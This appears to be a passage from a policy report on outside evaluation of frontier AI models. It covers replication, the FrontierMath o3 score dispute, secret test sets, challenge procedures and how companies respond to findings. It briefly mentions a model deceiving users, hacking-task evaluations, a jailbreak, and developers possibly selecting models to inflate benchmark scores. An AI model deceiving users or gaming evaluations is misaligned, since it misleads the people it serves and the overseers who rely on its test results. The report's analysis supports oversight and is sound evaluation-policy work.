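Evaluators are justified in keeping test questions private while still using them, because developers might train on published ones, but that risk doesn't justify withholding the score or the method. Evaluators can also publish a few retired questions so that readers can judge the test's difficulty. Transcripts might reveal questions, so evaluators may have to limit access to approved researchers.

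Competitors could also learn from negative results. If a company spends $5 million discovering that a training method doesn't work, a rival that reads about it can save the money. This is a fair reason for companies to keep failed research to themselves, but most safety evaluations don't reveal that kind of information. A rival can't build a better model from knowing that another company's model deceived users in 3% of conversations. The rival might win some customers, but those customers would be making a better-informed choice. If a finding depends on a trade secret, the evaluator can redact the secret and still report the finding.

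Legal risk is a more complicated objection to publishing, because someone harmed by a model could use an adverse result to show that the company knew about the danger. Privacy law may also prevent an evaluator from publishing conversations with real people, which justifies removing or rewriting those conversations. But avoiding evidence of what the company knew is a poor reason to withhold a result, because the people at risk need that evidence most.

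If companies must publish every adverse result but can choose how much to test, fear of lawsuits could lead them to test very little. A careful company that found and published ten problems might look worse than a careless one that never checked. A duty to report should therefore come with a minimum amount of required testing. Courts and regulators could also give companies credit for problems they find, disclose and fix promptly.

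A duty to report might also produce many weak studies. TAIRC distinguishes negative results from invalid ones, in which the data, code or method is too poor to support any conclusion. It would put invalid results in a review of methods, not in the evidence about a system. This is sensible, but evaluators look much harder for mistakes when they dislike a result, and a team whose model did badly can nearly always find something wrong with the test. The plan should therefore state in advance what would make the test invalid, such as a grader that disagrees with human experts more than 10% of the time. If the team later discovers an unexpected fault, it should keep the entry in the register and explain the fault.

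A large number of studies isn't a big problem when the records are short and readers can search and filter them. Someone looking for evidence about a 1% failure rate could exclude every test with fewer than 300 trials. Several small tests can also be informative together if all of them are available, but readers who see only the ones with striking results would be better off seeing none.

The last objection is that null results can give false reassurance. A newspaper might report the biology trial as proof that AI can't help anyone make a weapon, and a company might cite it years later to reassure people about a much more capable model. But withholding the trial would have left people to rely on guesses or on the written tests, which exaggerated the danger from the models of the time. Evaluators can make a null result harder to misuse by putting its limits in the headline finding. Hong and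 colleagues' result could read: "In mid-2025, AI models did not produce a large increase in the share of novices who completed these tasks; the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one."

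## How a finding is repeated, contested and acted on

After an evaluator publishes a result, others may want to check it. Northlake, the developer of Tern 3, might think Harbour Lane's 45% score is too high, while a rival evaluator might think it is too low. How they can settle this depends on what Harbour Lane kept from the evaluation and what access to Tern 3 Northlake still allows.

### Reanalysis and replication

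Reanalysis means checking a result against its original data and transcripts without running the test again. Suppose a reviewer reads Tern 3's 90 successful transcripts and finds that in 12 of them the flag was in a file that staff had mistakenly left on the target machine. The corrected score is 78 out of 200, or 39%. Reanalysis works well for catching grading mistakes like this one, but it can't show how the model would have done with a better scaffold.

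Replication means running the evaluation again. If a second team uses the same tested object and method, any difference larger than chance must come from a mistake or something nobody recorded. Often the team can only get an equivalent tested object, one whose differences should not affect the finding, such as the same weights on another company's servers. A matching result is then more informative because it shows that the finding doesn't depend on those differences, but a conflicting result is harder to interpret because either the original finding or the assumption of equivalence could be wrong.

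| What the checker needs | Reanalysis | Replication, same tested object | Replication, equivalent tested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | All of them | Helpful for tracing a difference | Helpful for tracing a difference |
| Grader code | Yes | The same version | The same version, or a new one to test the grader |
| Task set | Enough to judge the answers | The same tasks | The same tasks, or new ones of the same kind |
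| Model access | None | The same checkpoint, settings, scaffold and safeguards | A system similar enough for the claim |
| Budget | Mostly staff time | Staff time and the original token budget | Staff time and a comparable token budget |

### What joint tests by national institutes found

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and that the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's.

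The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on how long the model could reason and to parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The conditions were close to ideal because anyone could download the model, the test was public and the teams met every week. Without the logs, the teams would have had no good way to choose between the three official scores.

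The teams also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. This time the difference came from the prompts rather than a mistake. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the others gave basic instructions. Each score was correct for its prompt, so the institutes looked at the range of scores across prompting strategies, which is more useful to a reader than any one score.

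*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which tested safeguards in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how the institutes varied the settings of two unnamed models on two sets of hacking tasks, Intercode and the harder Cybench.

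Most of the changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. A higher temperature reduced one model's success rate but not the other's, perhaps because the second model's other sampling settings already limited its randomness. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect in the main analysis. Without their Python tool, the models ran Python from the command line, although one model's token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold.

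Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also made almost no difference. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly used the extra tokens on approaches that didn't work. In the UK AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, however, an increase from 10 million to 100 million tokens helped a lot. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting doesn't matter just because it didn't matter for an earlier model.

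For anyone planning a replication, the most useful finding is how much results can vary between attempts at the same task. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of those 45 tasks on any attempt, a score based on one attempt per task would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if the tasks stayed the same. Two runs could then differ by almost 12 points by chance. Five attempts per task would reduce that difference to about 5 points. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

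The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by the network. This is a pity, because the exercises cost little compared with what they reveal, and the agents that companies now sell are much more complicated than those tested in July 2025.

### Two scores for o3

Developers and outside evaluators can also get very different scores for what appears to be the same model. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that most rival models had scored around 2%. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

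Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations for the difference between its own result and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing per problem, or it might have tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, added that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

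A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the later set included all 180, a model that still solved those 45 and none of the added ones would score 15.5%. The change of problems alone therefore can't explain a fall to 10%, so the model or its computing budget probably mattered too.

OpenAI had disclosed some of this. Gülen (2025) reports that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. But people remembered the 25% figure, and customers never got the system that achieved it. Epoch AI had found a similar gap with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Epoch AI as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods." A tested-object record from OpenAI would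 have quickly answered most of these questions.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

Outsiders had another reason to doubt the 25%. Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would get only the problems.

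Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them and didn't name the company. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems.

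A written promise not to train on the problems would not have answered every concern. As several commenters pointed out, a company that holds the problems can still test one version of a model after another on them and keep whatever raises the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. For months after the announcement, even the people who had built the test couldn't say what the score meant, though none of this shows that OpenAI did anything wrong with the problems.

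The held-out set could have revealed only severe cheating. Suppose a model scores about 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see, and Epoch AI compares that with the model's score on the 50 held-out problems. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. A model that had gained 10 points from familiarity with the problems would probably have passed.

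Epoch AI can test any company's models on these problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A third organisation that wanted to replicate Epoch AI's 10% would therefore have needed permission from OpenAI, whose score was in question. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers to its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, and promises everyone the same terms.

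### Public tests and secret tests

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it, but it also means that hardly anyone can find its mistakes. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, says the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Comparisons between models had therefore been fairly reliable, but the original scores had understated the percentage of such problems that AI could solve.

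Checking a small random sample would probably have revealed this sooner. With errors in 42% of the problems, a random dozen would contain about five bad ones and have only about a 1 in 700 chance of containing none. Epoch AI had made 12 problems public, but readers can't assume it picked them at random, and checking one could take an expert hours. An evaluator with a secret test could pay two or three outside experts to check a random sample before releasing the first results, and publish the error rate they find.

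Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test questions from many widely used benchmarks in training data. They recommend held-out questions under strict access controls, frequent new questions, and long-term funding for this work outside the frontier laboratories.

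New questions make replication harder because they can change a score even if the model stays the same. Running one model on the old and new versions of the test would show how much of the change came from the questions. It also helps to keep the old results available, as Epoch AI does with *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

A custodian could hold the secret tasks and run them for anyone who meets published conditions. A developer would get its score, and a rival evaluator could ask for a rerun, without either seeing the tasks. The FrontierMath case suggests that no developer should own the tasks or have special access to them, and that the custodian should disclose its funders before anyone contributes tasks.

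The tasks also have to stay secret while the model answers them, which is difficult when the model runs on its developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models. Google DeepMind has tried this in its pilot with AVERI, and MINT Research reports that the company's staff expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

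For some subjects, a test can be completely open. Epoch AI runs models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The problems have no answer key to leak, and where Epoch AI has published a formal proof, anyone can check it by computer. This approach doesn't help much with safety tests, because no computer can verify that a model would never deceive its users, and nobody should publish a working plan for a pathogen so that others can check it.

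### Old models, costs and confidential evidence

Even with the right tasks, a second team may find that the developer has retired the model or changed the endpoint. The team can use answers saved by the first evaluator to detect a change, but it still can't test the old model. A developer could solve most of this problem by keeping every checkpoint that a published safety evaluation depends on for, say, five years, together with the software that served it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

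Running such a model is much more expensive than storing it, because it needs a lot of specialised hardware. The developer could bring old models back for a few weeks each year and let several evaluators share the time. It would also have to keep guarding them, since a dangerous model would still be a risk if it were stolen after a better one came out.

Nobody can afford to replicate every finding. France's national evaluation institute, as summarised by AISI, advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, then begin with light tests. The same advice suits replication. If a company has already withdrawn a model, rerunning a test that gave an adverse result may not be worth much. A reassuring result that a company is using to justify a release is worth checking, and reanalysing the logs is usually the cheapest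 way to start.

For confidential evidence, Kalkar and colleagues point to the "data vaults" in the EU's Digital Services Act, which let researchers study a platform's data under limits on what they copy and keep. A similar secure room would let a second team read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusions. Readers would still have to trust both teams, but they would have a second opinion.

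### A procedure for challenging a finding

When a company and an evaluator disagree today, their contract usually determines what happens. Charnock and colleagues warn about exit clauses. These may encourage companies to take part, but they also let companies keep adverse findings from the public, so readers learn only that a review took place. Disputes about which findings to include in a public summary can also delay its release. A fair procedure would have to apply from the start of testing and prevent either side from leaving because of the results.

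Kalkar and colleagues propose most of the parts of such a procedure:

1. The company gets a fixed period to correct the problem or dispute the finding, and has to give its reasons in writing. When the evaluator retests a corrected system, it also checks that the fix hasn't caused related problems.
2. If they still disagree about the substance, a second evaluator or group of evaluators reviews the finding. The fund administrator selects them, they had no part in the original work, and the pooled fund's protected reserve pays them.
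3. If they disagree about access to evidence, an arbitration authority decides. The company can offer alternative evidence, but the authority's decision is final and legally binding.
4. Anything that remains unresolved stays visible in the record of the assessment.

It makes sense to separate the second and third steps. An arbitrator can reasonably decide whether Northlake must hand over its server logs, but someone who can read the transcripts and rerun the tasks should decide whether Tern 3's score should be 45% or 39%.

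Suppose Northlake complains about the 12 flags in leftover files, and the reviewers agree. They also notice that 31 failed attempts ran out of tokens. Restarting only those attempts with a larger budget would inflate the score by giving the model a second chance on its failures. The reviewers should either continue the attempts from where they stopped or rerun all 200. At 100 million tokens per attempt and $2 per million, continuing the 31 would cost at most about $5,600 in computing, and a full rerun would cost at most $40,000.

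The main danger is delay. If a dispute takes three months and the company releases a new model every two, the company can use the dispute to hold back the finding until a newer model has replaced the one tested. The evaluator should therefore publish the original finding on schedule, marked as disputed and with the company's reply next to it, then update it when the reviewers finish.

### Who may bring a challenge

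The arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues describe handles grievances between evaluators and companies. Other people can complain to the body that supervises evaluators, but they have to hope that it then inspects the evaluation.

Letting only companies challenge findings would slowly bias the record in their favour, because they have no reason to report that a finding about them is too lenient. Suppose evaluators publish 100 findings and 20 are wrong, ten of them too harsh and ten too lenient. Companies challenge the ten harsh ones and rightly win every time. The record is now more accurate, with ten errors instead of 20, but all ten favour the companies.

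Outside researchers should also be able to challenge findings. To keep the number of challenges manageable, they could be required to identify a specific finding and give evidence that would change it, such as a bug in the published grader or a replication with a different result. They should also declare their interests. Competitors should be allowed to bring challenges, since they have a strong motive to find real mistakes and the reviewers can check their claims. If the evidence is confidential, the reviewers could examine it on the challenger's behalf and publish an answer with their reasons.

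A member of the public will rarely be able to dispute a confidence interval, but may know that a product did something the evaluators said it wouldn't do. A simple form for reporting such incidents would probably be more useful to most people than a right to a full review. Companies can afford far more challenges than universities or charities, so the fund could set aside part of its reserve for outsiders' cases.

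### Whether companies act on findings

Outside evaluations protect no one if companies ignore the findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence of how companies and governments had responded to such evaluations, and published their results in November 2026 as *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

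They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard according to frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and publicly connected it to the finding. They found that 40 of the 211 findings had a documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

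The 86% may include dangers that companies addressed, because a company that read a report and quietly retrained its model would count as not having responded. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace. But a company that credits an outside report for a fix might have made the same fix without it, so the other 25 cases don't prove that evaluations changed anything. The study also depends on the researchers' judgement about which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and it can't include findings that contracts kept secret.

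Even on the generous assumption that companies quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, would have had no response. A customer or regulator can't tell the quiet fixes from the findings that companies ignored, which is reason enough to want public responses.

Companies have no obligation to listen to the evaluators who test their models, as Transformer pointed out in its article on GPT-5.5. A modest first requirement would be for companies to answer every significant adverse finding publicly within 30 days, saying whether they have fixed the problem, will fix it by a certain date, dispute the finding or accept the risk, and why. They would not have to make a change after every finding, since an evaluator may be wrong, or a fix may make the model worse in other ways. The Belfer Center study recommends formal arrangements for response, verification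 and follow-up, drawing on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

A claim that a problem has been fixed also needs to be checked. Under a rule like this, the public record would have listed OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak as unverified until an outside evaluator had tried the jailbreak again.
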